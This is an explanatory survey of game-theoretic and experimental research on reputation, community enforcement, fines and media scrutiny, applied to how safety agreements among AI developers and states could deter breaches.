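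Suppose half of all cars need a new engine, and drivers see a 10 percent chance that a mechanic is dishonest. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. After one replacement, the chance that the mechanic is dishonest rises to 18 percent, even if the car needed a new engine. An honest mechanic close to losing all future business may then do a tune-up on a car that needs an engine, because a tune-up shows that the mechanic is honest. Drivers who foresee this have no reason to hire such a mechanic, and the market can collapse although nearly all mechanics are honest. This happens because drivers see which repair the mechanic did but not which one the car needed. A developer that halts a training run for good safety reasons could face a similar problem if outsiders took every halt as a sign of carelessness.

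A good reputation may also take too long to earn. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studies buyers who see earlier buyers' choices but only a limited number of the seller's past actions. The paper cites markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder in developing countries, where buyers have remained distrustful. In some equilibria, buyers learn so slowly that even a very patient seller does no better than in the worst equilibrium of a single round. This can still happen if each buyer sees ten past actions instead of five.

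Pei finds that random inspections of a small share of products can solve the problem if inspectors certify the good ones and nobody can forge the certificate. Publishing only the names of bad products does not work. Suppose buyers think that 5 percent of products are good and inspectors check a tenth of them. A certificate raises the belief that a product is good to 100 percent. If inspectors issue only warnings, the absence of a warning raises it to just 5.5 percent, because most bad products escape inspection. Whether honest conduct is worthwhile can therefore depend on how the disclosure rule is designed.

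### Punishment by people the breach did not harm

Much of the reputational cost to B would come from customers, employees and governments that its breach did not directly hurt. Game theorists call punishment by such parties community enforcement. Punishing involves some loss for the punisher, so everyone would prefer that others do it. This problem is called second-order free-riding.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains how. In every round, each player meets a random partner whose identity it does not know. It cooperates until it encounters cheating, then cheats everyone it meets. Those partners begin cheating too, and cooperation collapses throughout the community. A sufficiently patient player therefore avoids starting the collapse.

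The punishment may break down at the first victim, who may prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating. Cheating the next partner would bring the victim a gain in that round but help spread a collapse that later hurts the victim too. Kandori's solution works if a player loses enough by cooperating with a cheat, because the victim then has a strong reason to protect itself. Pei points out that this loss has to become implausibly large as the community grows.

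Ellison (1994) found a way around this by making the punishment milder. After each round, a random draw that everyone sees may trigger an amnesty, which returns all players to cooperation. With an amnesty in prospect, victims gain less from slowing the collapse, so they are more willing to punish. The punishment still has to last long enough on average to deter the first breach. Ellison showed that both conditions can be met for any prisoner's dilemma and any finite community if the players are patient enough. Such players can also cooperate most of the time even if each occasionally breaches by accident. An amnesty works less well if some members always cheat, because others may then see no point in returning to cooperation.

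The simple version of contagion fails in a market of buyers and sellers, because a buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing to buy from the next, who is probably honest. In a safety agreement, contagion would also share a drawback with grim trigger, since parties would respond to unsafe conduct with more unsafe conduct.

### Labels and the cost of finding out

Targeted punishment requires information about who did what. Kandori also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or license, and the community revises the labels systematically. Members can then cooperate with those in good standing and withhold cooperation from the rest. A regulator or an industry body could issue such a label, but unless the law forbids dealing with unlicensed firms, the label matters only to the extent that others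 act on it.

Someone has to keep the labels accurate, and Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, mention credit bureaus and the judges of medieval merchant law as institutions that could do it. They ask how far gossip can replace these institutions. In their model, each buyer sees a few neighboring trades, gets tips from a few other people, and refuses to deal with any seller they know has cheated. In a large market, the number of contacts each buyer needs for this to work grows roughly with the square root of the number of traders, so a market four times as large requires only about twice as many contacts per buyer.

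The result changes if buyers must spend money or effort on contacts. If every seller were honest, no buyer would spend anything to find out about them, and sellers could then cheat unnoticed. In a large market, every equilibrium therefore includes some cheating, which gives buyers a reason to stay informed. If getting information takes too much money or effort, trade stops. Second-order free-riding thus affects investigation as well as punishment. Free public audit reports would help because buyers would no longer save anything by leaving the investigation to others.

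### Honest failures and high stakes

Even with good records, outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure came from cheating or bad luck. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models a large population whose members repeatedly meet new partners. A joint project succeeds with probability p if both cooperate, and always fails if either cheats. Each player sees the partner's past successes and failures but not who caused them.

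The best strategy in Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model is a forgiving kind of contagion. After a failure, a random draw decides whether a cooperating player stays in good standing or becomes a permanent defector. The chance of becoming a defector has to be high enough to deter cheating, so some players who did nothing wrong become defectors too. Their later partners then suffer failures, and some of those partners also become defectors. Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider only equilibria in which partners never settle for an outcome if both would do better under another that is also stable given what each expects later.

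Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 point to each player and mutual cheating zero, and let g be the extra gain from cheating a cooperator. The largest possible share of cooperators is

(1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p],

provided that p is at least 4g/(1 + g)². Otherwise nobody cooperates. Average welfare is the square of that share, because a meeting produces cooperation only if both partners are in good standing. For comparison, two patient partners who deal only with each other, and who respond to failures by sometimes ending cooperation for good, can achieve 1 − g(1 − p)/p. The table uses these formulas for projects that fail 10 percent of the time in spite of honest effort.

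| Extra gain from cheating (g) | Highest welfare with community enforcement | Highest welfare in a fixed partnership |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 93% |
| 1 | 0% | 89% |

Community enforcement weakens quickly as the temptation to defect grows, and eventually it fails completely. The game between A and B corresponds to a g of 1, so in a large population with this kind of monitoring, any rate of honest failure would rule out cooperation. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement has a comparative advantage in low-stakes relationships, such as between people who exchange advice or recommend each other for jobs.

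Community enforcement is least suited to agreements that have high stakes and leave room for honest failure, and an agreement on frontier AI development would have both features. But only a few developers would take part, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so they would be more like fixed partners. An audit that reliably separated accidents from deliberate breaches would also reduce the noise that the result depends on.

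### Specialized enforcers

Modern societies leave most serious punishment to police, courts and regulators. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this arrangement with community enforcement, using a model where producers can give up some of their own payoff to help one another. Enforcers also benefit from that cooperation, and they can give up some of their payoff to punish any producer who doesn't contribute.

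In the model, enforcers bear that cost because producers threaten to stop cooperating altogether if an enforcer lets an offender off. This supports the earlier objection that fines, too, depend on what people choose to do.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that adding community punishment to official punishment can weaken deterrence. Enforcers punish because they value the cooperation that follows. If each offense also led producers to withdraw from cooperation, enforcers would have less to protect and would not be willing to punish as harshly. When official punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is for enforcers to punish an offender once, as harshly as they are willing to, and for everyone then to return to cooperation at once, with producers adding no punishment of their own.

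When official punishment is weaker, it works best together with a response from the community. The offender may have to contribute more than others for a time, or the others may exclude it from the benefits of cooperation. Official punishment would probably be weaker in international AI agreements, because no world authority can easily punish a powerful state or the companies it protects.

Specialized enforcement is also more robust to accidents. Under pure contagion, one mistaken breach can make cooperation collapse throughout the system, whereas a collapse with enforcers requires both a mistake by a producer and a mistake by the enforcer who should have responded.

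### How to judge those who punish

Evolutionary theorists study the same problem without assuming that anyone reasons about the future. In their models, a strategy spreads because those who use it do well. In what they call indirect reciprocity, a person who helps others later receives help from third parties.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) proposed a simple version called image scoring. A person's score rises after helping someone and falls after refusing, and others help those with good scores. Suppose that helping costs the giver c and brings the recipient b, and that people help anyone they do not know to be uncooperative. A person who always helps gets b − c per round on average. A person who never helps still receives b from those who do not know of the refusals. If q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation, this comes to (1 − q)b. Helping therefore pays if

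q > c/b.

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 4, people need to know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time for cooperation to last. This gives uncooperative people a reason to hide their records, which makes reputations known less often.

Under image scoring, someone who refuses to help a known cheat loses points just like someone who refuses to help an honest person. Punishing a cheat therefore damages the punisher's reputation, and third parties treat the punisher worse. It may be safer to help everyone, including cheats, so punishment collapses.

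Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) searched systematically for rules of judgment that avoid this and found eight that sustain high levels of cooperation and resist invasion by other strategies. Under all eight, a person in good standing keeps it after refusing to help someone in bad standing. Observers must therefore know something about the recipient as well as the act. In an AI agreement, a developer that stops sharing safety research with a proven cheat should not count as having broken its own promise to share. The drafters could write that exception into the text to help others recognize the response as legitimate.

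The eight rules work well when everyone agrees about who is in good standing. Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found that most of them stop being stable when people observe privately and sometimes make mistakes, and that cooperation can fall considerably even where one of the rules takes hold. Suppose developer C wrongly concludes that B has cheated and refuses to work with B. A, who knows B is innocent, sees the refusal as unjustified and thinks badly of C. If A then refuses to work with C, anyone who still trusts C will think badly of A. One error can lead to a series of disputes in which every party believes it is punishing a wrongdoer.

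Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, later found that people can largely agree about reputations without a central authority if each bases an opinion on several observations and tolerates some bad behavior. But developers rarely get several chances to observe a rival's compliance with a safety agreement, and a single serious breach may be too dangerous to overlook. A public inspector could give them a common verdict sooner, but only if they all trusted the inspector.

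## Models of AI races and safety agreements

Models of AI races often include the penalty for unsafe conduct directly in the payoffs, as the regulator did by subtracting 1.5 points for every breach. Fewer models derive the penalty from what rivals, customers or governments would choose to do. The two approaches can lead to different predictions, especially near the end of a race, when the threat of a later response is a weak deterrent.

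### Races in which exposure has a fixed price

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams competing to be first to dominate a field of AI. Reaching the goal takes W rounds of safe work. A safe team pays a cost c each round and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe team avoids that cost and advances at a speed s > 1. Each round, the teams share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

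If a team works unsafely, there is also a set chance in each round that someone discovers it, in which case nobody uses the team's products and it earns nothing for that round. Han and colleagues call this "a simple form of regulation", though it looks at least as much like a customer boycott. However, customers in the model don't make decisions. When both teams are discovered, neither sells anything, whereas real customers who needed a product might buy one anyway.

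In their main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000. An unsafe team facing a safe one earns 2.4 points a round from the market, and the safe team earns 0.6 after paying for safety. If the race takes 100 rounds of safe work, the unsafe team finishes in about 67 rounds, earning about 160 points before it wins the prize. Even if inspectors exposed it in every round, it would lose only 160 of its 10,160 points.

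Exposure therefore hardly matters in a short race, and the result depends on speed (s) and the risk of disaster (p_r). Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy those doing well. When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but safe work prevails only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). The second threshold is higher because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe one. With s at 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, both teams would be better off working safely, yet unsafe work takes over. Below 33 percent, they count unsafe work as better for welfare, but they measure welfare by the average payoff of the teams in the race.

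Another penalty in the model is more like a lost reputation, because an exposed team earns nothing from the market in any later round. In a short race the penalty changes nothing, because the team can still win the prize. In a long race it has the same effect as certain detection in every round.

Retaliation by a rival works no better in a short race. Some teams in the model play tit-for-tat, starting with safe work. By the time such a team retaliates by switching to unsafe work, its unsafe rival is already ahead. Both then advance at the same speed, so the rival still wins the whole prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary repeated dilemmas, in which reciprocity usually promotes cooperation.

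If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per round, and market income matters far more. Safe teams and reciprocating teams can then both compete with unsafe ones. Reciprocating teams do better when detection is unlikely, and always-safe teams do better when it is likely. A reputational response from rivals or customers can therefore restrain a developer in a long contest for market share, but probably not in a short race for one enormous prize.

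### Punishment that slows the offender

Speed decides short races, so in their 2020 paper Han and colleagues let a safe team give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival. They suggest the team could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate. In practice, a report would slow the rival only if other people acted on it. The model omits this step and cuts the rival's speed by a fixed amount, however often the rival has been unsafe.

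The decision to punish, by contrast, is endogenous, because punishing spreads only if teams that punish do well. It can spread even when punishing is very wasteful. Suppose s is 1.5 and a punisher cuts both its rival's speed and its own by 1.125, so that its own progress goes slightly into reverse. Punishers still tend to displace unsafe teams once p_r exceeds about 56 percent, compared with 78 percent for safe teams that never punish. But second-order free-riding is also a problem here. Once the unsafe teams have gone, safe teams that never punish do just as well as punishers, and as these non-punishers become more common, unsafe teams can return.

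Another drawback of punishing all unsafe work in these models is that it suppresses risk-taking when the danger is low and both teams would gain from moving fast. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) therefore let teams choose whether to promise to work safely, and only those that break a promise can be punished. At low risk, unsafe teams that make no promise dominate. At intermediate risk, the most successful teams promise to be safe and punish partners who break theirs. When the risk is high enough, teams work safely without promising anything.

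A team that refuses to promise still faces a consequence, because punishing teams work safely only with a partner who has also committed. This consequence comes from the other team's strategy, whereas the punishment for breaking a promise is again a fixed cut in speed. The size of that cut can decide which team wins. In one example, punishment slows the violator from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher finishes first. If the violator slowed only to 1, it would still win, and its speed has to fall by more than about 0.8 for the punisher to win.

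Han and colleagues find that cheats can survive when punishing them is inefficient, and suggest "directly affecting the player's publicly available reputation" as one remedy. The violator's loss of speed would then depend on how engineers, investors and suppliers reacted, which the model does not include, instead of being a fixed cut. If their reactions slowed the violator by only 0.5, the promise would fail to deter cheating in a case where the model predicts that a fixed cut of 1 would deter it.

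In another version, an outside institution punishes violators without any loss to the safe team. Han and colleagues describe the commitments as binding and propose legal contracts to enforce them, so this version is closer to an imposed sanction than to reputation. The model does not explain why the institution would always act.

### Fines that deter cheating but not joining

A harsh penalty can keep developers from joining an international agreement, and the agreement can restrain only those that join. Suppose a developer gains 5 points from membership and loses 2 by following the rules. A member that secretly breaks the rules avoids that loss and gains another 3 points, but loses 1 by hiding the breach. Inspectors impose a penalty F on half of the members that cheat and, by mistake, on 10 percent of those that comply.

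Cheating brings 4 points more than complying but adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a penalty of F points. Complying is therefore better if 0.4F is greater than 4, so F must be above 10. An honest member gains 3 points by joining but has a 10% chance of being penalized by mistake, so joining is worthwhile only if 0.1F is less than 3, or F is below 30. The range from 10 to 30 is the "fine window". Better detection widens it by lowering the minimum, and fewer mistakes widen it at both ends.

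F cannot simply stand for reputational loss, because a legislature can set a fine of 20 but not a reputational loss of 20. If customers also thought less of a developer that refused to join, staying out would no longer be worth zero and the upper limit would change.

Suppose instead that there is no fine and that the other members permanently expel any developer that inspectors report. The penalty is then what the developer would have gained from future membership, which is about 8.6 points if its discount factor, δ, is 0.8, and 14.2 if δ is 0.9. Deterrence still requires 10 points, so expulsion is a sufficient penalty only in the second case. The members cannot raise the penalty at will, because it can't exceed the value of membership. But it doesn't discourage developers from joining, since an expelled developer is no worse off than one that never joined.

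The other members must also be willing to carry out the threat of expulsion. If the agreement is worth more when it covers more of the world's advanced AI development, expelling a leading developer hurts the remaining members. They may prefer to accept an apology, which is again the problem of renegotiation.

### When users respond to the news

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes customers who make decisions. The paper opens with the example of a Google search feature, introduced in 2024, that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread through social media and then the press, and Google improved the feature.

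In the model, developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, and users choose whether to adopt it. Some users always adopt and others never do. The rest rely on one of two kinds of media. Reliable outlets investigate developers and are usually right, but users pay for their reports. Unreliable outlets are free, but their recommendations are no more accurate than a coin toss.

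Suppose that a developer earns 0.4 points from each user who adopts its product, that safety costs 0.1 points per user, and that reliable outlets are right 90 percent of the time. If every user follows those outlets, a safe developer earns 0.36 points per user before subtracting the cost of safety, and an unsafe one earns 0.04. The reputational cost of being unsafe is the difference, 0.32, well above the cost of safety. If only a fifth of users follow reliable outlets, the difference shrinks to 0.064 and the developer does better to be unsafe. Safety is the better choice for the developer only if at least 31 percent of users follow them.

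Whether enough users pay for the reports depends on what the reports are worth to them. Suppose a safe product gains users 0.4 points, an unsafe one loses them 0.8, and reports that are right 90 percent of the time cost 0.1. Paying for the reports is then the best choice when between about 41 and 82 percent of products are safe. Below that range users do better to avoid AI altogether, and above it they do better to adopt every product without checking.

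Good reporting makes unsafe products unprofitable, so most products become safe and users stop paying for reports. Developers then cut corners again, the reports regain their value, and the cycle repeats. The reputational cost therefore rises and falls even though prices and the accuracy of the reporting stay the same.

The system can also collapse into a state where developers make only unsafe products and users adopt none of them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies and found that 38.6 percent ended this way. In one example, the population went through cycles when half the developers began as safe, but collapsed when 45 percent did. The collapse may not be permanent, since cooperation consistently recovered in simulations of small populations whose members occasionally try a new strategy at random.

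Media pressure also fails when reports are too inaccurate or too expensive, or when safety costs too much. With the other values held constant, cooperation broke down once the cost of reliable reports passed about 0.35 or the cost of safety passed about 0.25.

The model only partly derives the penalty, because the outlets make no choices. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues fix the outlets' accuracy and price, and leave out bias and users who hear from several sources. They also limit the harm from an unsafe product to its user. Many safety agreements would deal with dangers to everyone else, such as an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. If an unsafe AI model serves its own users as well as a safe one, they have no selfish reason to pay for reports or to switch, and the reputational cost in the paper's model drops to zero.

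### A race that ends with one breakthrough

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the whole penalty from a rival's response. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one eventually develops AGI, which ends the game.

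The model uses these symbols:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first, and B is the payoff to the other.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the expected cost of a disaster. Both countries bear it if AGI arrives while at least one of them is accelerating.
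- p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.
- C, D, E and F are what a country earns in a round without AGI. It gets C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, that country gets F and the other gets E. (F is no longer a fine.)

If the countries choose only once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The gain in a country's expected prize from accelerating then outweighs the added danger. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium even without later punishment. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium too, so each country still needs to believe that the other will hold back.

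Now suppose that both use grim trigger, so that a single breach leads both to accelerate until AGI arrives. Keeping the agreement is better than breaking it if

c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the long-run advantage of mutual restraint over mutual acceleration. It is the sum of the disaster cost avoided and the extra income from restraint, which is C − D multiplied by p/(1 − p), the average number of rounds that end without AGI. The right side is the one-time advantage of accelerating while the other country holds back, which includes a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round and extra income if it does not.

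Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3, c = 10, C = 2, D = 1, F = 4 and E = 0. If the countries choose only once, accelerating adds 16 points to the expected prize and 10 points of danger, so both would accelerate. The table shows what happens when the game can continue.

| p | Average number of rounds until AGI | Left side | Right side | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 4.3 | Yes |
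| 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 10.25 | 13.4 | No |

With these payoffs, cooperation fails when p is below about 0.41. E does not appear in this condition, but it helps make the threat credible. A country that kept to the baseline while its rival accelerated would earn nothing in the meantime and would probably lose the race, so it has good reason to accelerate too.

The disaster cost, c, is not itself a reputational cost, because it comes from the technology and not from anyone's decision to treat the offender worse. But a rival's decision to accelerate in later rounds exposes the offender to it. The total loss from that response is

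p × {c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D)}.

The future loss from a breach is 17.1 points when p is 0.9, 5.5 when p is 0.5 and about 2 when p is 0.2. The immediate gain, after allowing for the added danger in that round, is 2.4, 4 and 5.2 respectively. Treating the loss as a constant 17.1 would therefore lead to the wrong prediction that the agreement holds when p is 0.2. It breaks down at that value because there would probably be no later round in which to punish a breach.

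Shared fear of disaster supports much of this cooperation. If both governments saw no such danger in acceleration, c would be zero and p would have to be above about 0.84 instead of 0.41. Evidence that convinced both of the danger could therefore strengthen an agreement more than a threat of retaliation could, particularly late in the race.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all the payoffs and agree on the risks, and they point out that punishment works only if each country can detect a breach by the other. They also keep p constant, although it may fall as the technology advances. If both governments knew when p would become too low for cooperation, each could expect the agreement to end then. As in a game with a known last round, the agreement could unravel long before AGI was close.

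Repetition does not always encourage cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, as do AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate over time.

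### Promises by a state that no longer needs partners

In the RAND model, the game stops when AGI arrives, so nobody has to keep a promise afterwards. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what happens if the winner has promised not to abuse its power. They consider a United States whose AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but worry that rivals who feared it might go to war to prevent it. A believable promise not to threaten other countries' survival could make that war less likely.

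Governments often make promises credible by making them publicly. A leader who breaks one faces audience costs, the losses that voters or other governments inflict in response. Patell and Guest expect these costs to be weak here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments normally hold one another to account through repeated dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need anything from them, so the cost of losing their trust could become negligible.

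They do not expect the reputational cost of breaking the promise to fall to zero, since a country might still prefer being admired and prosperous to ruling others by force. But they doubt that this preference alone would make the promise credible. In their formal model, a public promise restrains an aggressive government only if breaking it costs at least as much as dominance is worth.

One difficulty has been called the *power-shift problem*. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Good conduct beforehand is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because one that planned to abuse its power would also behave well until it had the advantage. Conspicuous sacrifices are weak evidence too, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a peaceful one, so it would also make them.

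The *type-shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change. Models of reputation usually treat a player's type as fixed, but elections replace leaders, and leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose that a rival would lose 20 points in a preventive war and 100 points if it were dominated. Even if the rival is certain that the current American government is sincere, attacking is the better choice if the rival sees more than a 20 percent chance that the government will turn aggressive later.

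Patell and Guest consider escrow as a way to replace audience costs with a material loss. The United States would hand valuable assets to an independent third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. This raises three difficulties:

- If the United States gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise afterwards. One solution is to keep a large number of AI chips indefinitely in a country over which it has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.
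- The assets have to be valuable enough to deter a much richer future United States, but not so valuable that the present one refuses to hand them over.
- A state strong enough to dominate its rivals might simply take the assets back. The host could reduce this risk by destroying them as soon as it saw an attack on anyone.

Losing the chips would be closer to an imposed sanction than to a reputational cost, because the parties would agree on the size and trigger of the loss in advance. It would still depend on whether the host was willing to defy a superpower. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept it today.

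Their more hopeful argument is that rivals will probably be uncertain. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. A promise that the rival only partly believes may then be enough to prevent war. Suppose the rival from the earlier example sees a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it. If the rival is sure that the United States would abuse the advantage, its expected loss is 25 points, which is more than the 20 points that war would cost. Reducing the perceived chance of abuse to 60 percent lowers the expected loss to 15 points, which is less than the cost of war. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same reassurance would leave an expected loss of 60 points, and war would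 still cost less.

A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to last only until the rival catches up. Patell and Guest emphasize adversaries' doubts, but American doubts could also help. A government that is unsure whether it will become dominant, or for how long, still has a reputation to lose, because it has to plan for a future in which it needs allies and trading partners.

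## Laboratory experiments with people and AI agents

Outsiders cannot observe a company's discount factor or its beliefs about its rivals, but experimenters can set the payoffs, the chance of another round and what each player sees, then change one of these and observe the effect. They usually create a repeated game by having a computer determine at random, after each round, whether another follows. The players know the probability of another round, which serves as the discount factor, δ. They earn small sums that depend on their points.

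### Lasting partners

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. Partners stayed together for a whole game and saw each other's moves. The 2,415 participants made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Everyone played at least seven games in succession, so they had time to learn.

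δ affects cooperation much more once people have experience with the game. For one set of payoffs, the pooled estimates imply that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in the first game people play, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth. Apparently many participants had to lose a partner's cooperation a few times before the prospect of losing it kept them from defecting.

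In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the payoffs and δ meet a certain condition. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, depending on whether the game met that condition and a stricter one called risk dominance.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
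| Cooperation is also risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The theory is right that cooperation declines when it cannot be an equilibrium. But only about half of the participants tried cooperating when it could be an equilibrium, even after they had gained experience.

One reason is that the grim-trigger threshold leaves out what a player loses by cooperating with someone who cheats. If A keeps the agreement while B breaches, A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by breaching too. This loss matters to a developer that doubts its partner will cooperate. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger does at least as well as constant cheating against a partner who is equally likely to play either. For A and B, that requires a δ of at least two-thirds, while cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches one-half. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation was possible in equilibrium but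 not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in games played once.

Cooperation rates varied widely between experiments. With a δ of 0.875 and little to gain or lose from cheating, 86 percent cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In another experiment, δ was 0.75 and a lone cooperator lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have added. Almost nobody cooperated, although cooperation was an equilibrium there too.

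This gives the drafters of an agreement a way to encourage cooperation besides detection and punishment. If δ is 0.6 and the payoffs are those used for A and B, a developer should cooperate only if it sees at least a 67 percent chance that the other is following grim trigger. The agreement could protect a developer whose partner cheats, perhaps by letting it resume training at once or by compensating it. If this reduced the developer's loss from one point to a quarter of a point, the required chance would fall to 33 percent. The reputational cost of a breach under grim trigger would still be 1.5 points, but the parties would be more likely to be cooperating in the first place and so have something to lose.

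Participants were also more forgiving than grim trigger. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) that the survey reviews, some treatments added random errors to players' moves. Strategies that start by cooperating and then either forgive a breach or wait for more than one bad signal accounted for 47 percent of behavior without errors and 74 percent with them. Cooperation can survive this leniency. When Aoyagi and colleagues made 10 percent of signals wrong, with a δ of 0.9, 73 percent of experienced participants cooperated in the first round if both partners saw the same signals, and 61 percent did if each saw only its own. Without errors, 65 percent cooperated.

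However, leniency means that a developer's first breach may go unpunished. The 4-point loss under grim trigger at a δ of 0.8 would then overstate the deterrent, perhaps by a lot.

Participants also cooperated less when cheating became more profitable. In Rojas (2012), they played sellers in a market where demand changed from round to round. They colluded less when they learned that demand would be high, as the theory of price wars during booms predicts.

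### What strangers need to know

Many of the outsiders who could punish an AI developer will deal with it only occasionally. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) compared participants who kept the same partner with participants matched at random in every round. The payoffs were equivalent to those of A and B, and δ was 0.9. The randomly matched participants played in anonymous groups of six or 14 and knew only what had happened in their own encounters. In theory, they could still cooperate through the kind of contagion that Kandori described.

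Among fixed partners, cooperation increased slightly with experience. Among strangers, contagion did not sustain cooperation, which soon fell to about the level of a game played once, in both small and large groups. Dal Bó and Fréchette find this especially striking because the same people stayed together from one game to the next, which gave them more future dealings than the stated δ implied.

Duffy and Ochs also showed some strangers their partner's last move and others the average payoff from their partner's previous match. Cooperation was higher in both cases, but only the second difference was statistically significant. They concluded that how people are matched affects cooperation more than the information they have about their partners. On this evidence, a public register of breaches would strengthen an agreement less than an arrangement that kept the same developers, auditors and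 large customers dealing with one another. However, an earlier experiment by Schwartz and colleagues (2000) found that information about partners' past behavior raised cooperation significantly, so the case against registers is not settled.

A record of past moves may help cooperation much more if it identifies the offender. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, put people in groups of four with a δ of 0.95. One version showed participants only their own encounters, another showed them every move in the group but not who had made it, and a third attached identities to the moves. By the fifth and last game, people who could see identities cooperated significantly more than those in either of the other versions, and seeing the group's moves without identities did not help much.

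The version with identities also makes it possible to compare how victims and outsiders respond. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated how often participants cooperated in the second round, depending on what their new partner had done in the first.

| | Partner cooperated in round 1 | Partner cheated in round 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner as in round 1 | 96% | 40% | 56 points |
| Different partner | 89% | 62% | 27 points |

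Outsiders punished people who had cheated someone else, but only about half as much as victims did. The conditions also favored cooperation, with four players, perfect records and little to gain by cheating. In a group of 14 whose members were not identified, cooperation was much closer to the level in a single-round game. A regulator who published industry-wide totals of safety violations would create conditions similar to the anonymous game, so a policy meant to create reputational costs should name the companies.

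*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) tested the kind of seller record used in online marketplaces. A buyer chose whether to pay, and the seller then chose whether to ship the goods. In one market, the traders were strangers without records. In a second, buyers could see how a seller had treated earlier customers, and in a third, each buyer dealt with the same seller throughout. Feedback improved trade substantially, but lasting partnerships improved it more.

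Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to a public goods problem. A buyer who takes a chance on an unproven seller produces information that mostly benefits later buyers. When the buyer keeps dealing with the same seller, the buyer benefits from that information too. If so, publishing records solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to generate them. A government that wanted customers to respond to the safety records of AI developers might have to pay for testing as well as publish the results.

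### Gossip, punishment and rules

Participants in these experiments could respond to a cheat only by cooperating less. In other experiments, people could tell others about a cheat or pay to reduce the cheat's earnings. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared the two in a four-round game in which group members could contribute to a common fund or keep their money. Some could send notes about fellow members to those members' future partners. Others could pay to reduce a member's earnings by three units for each unit they spent.

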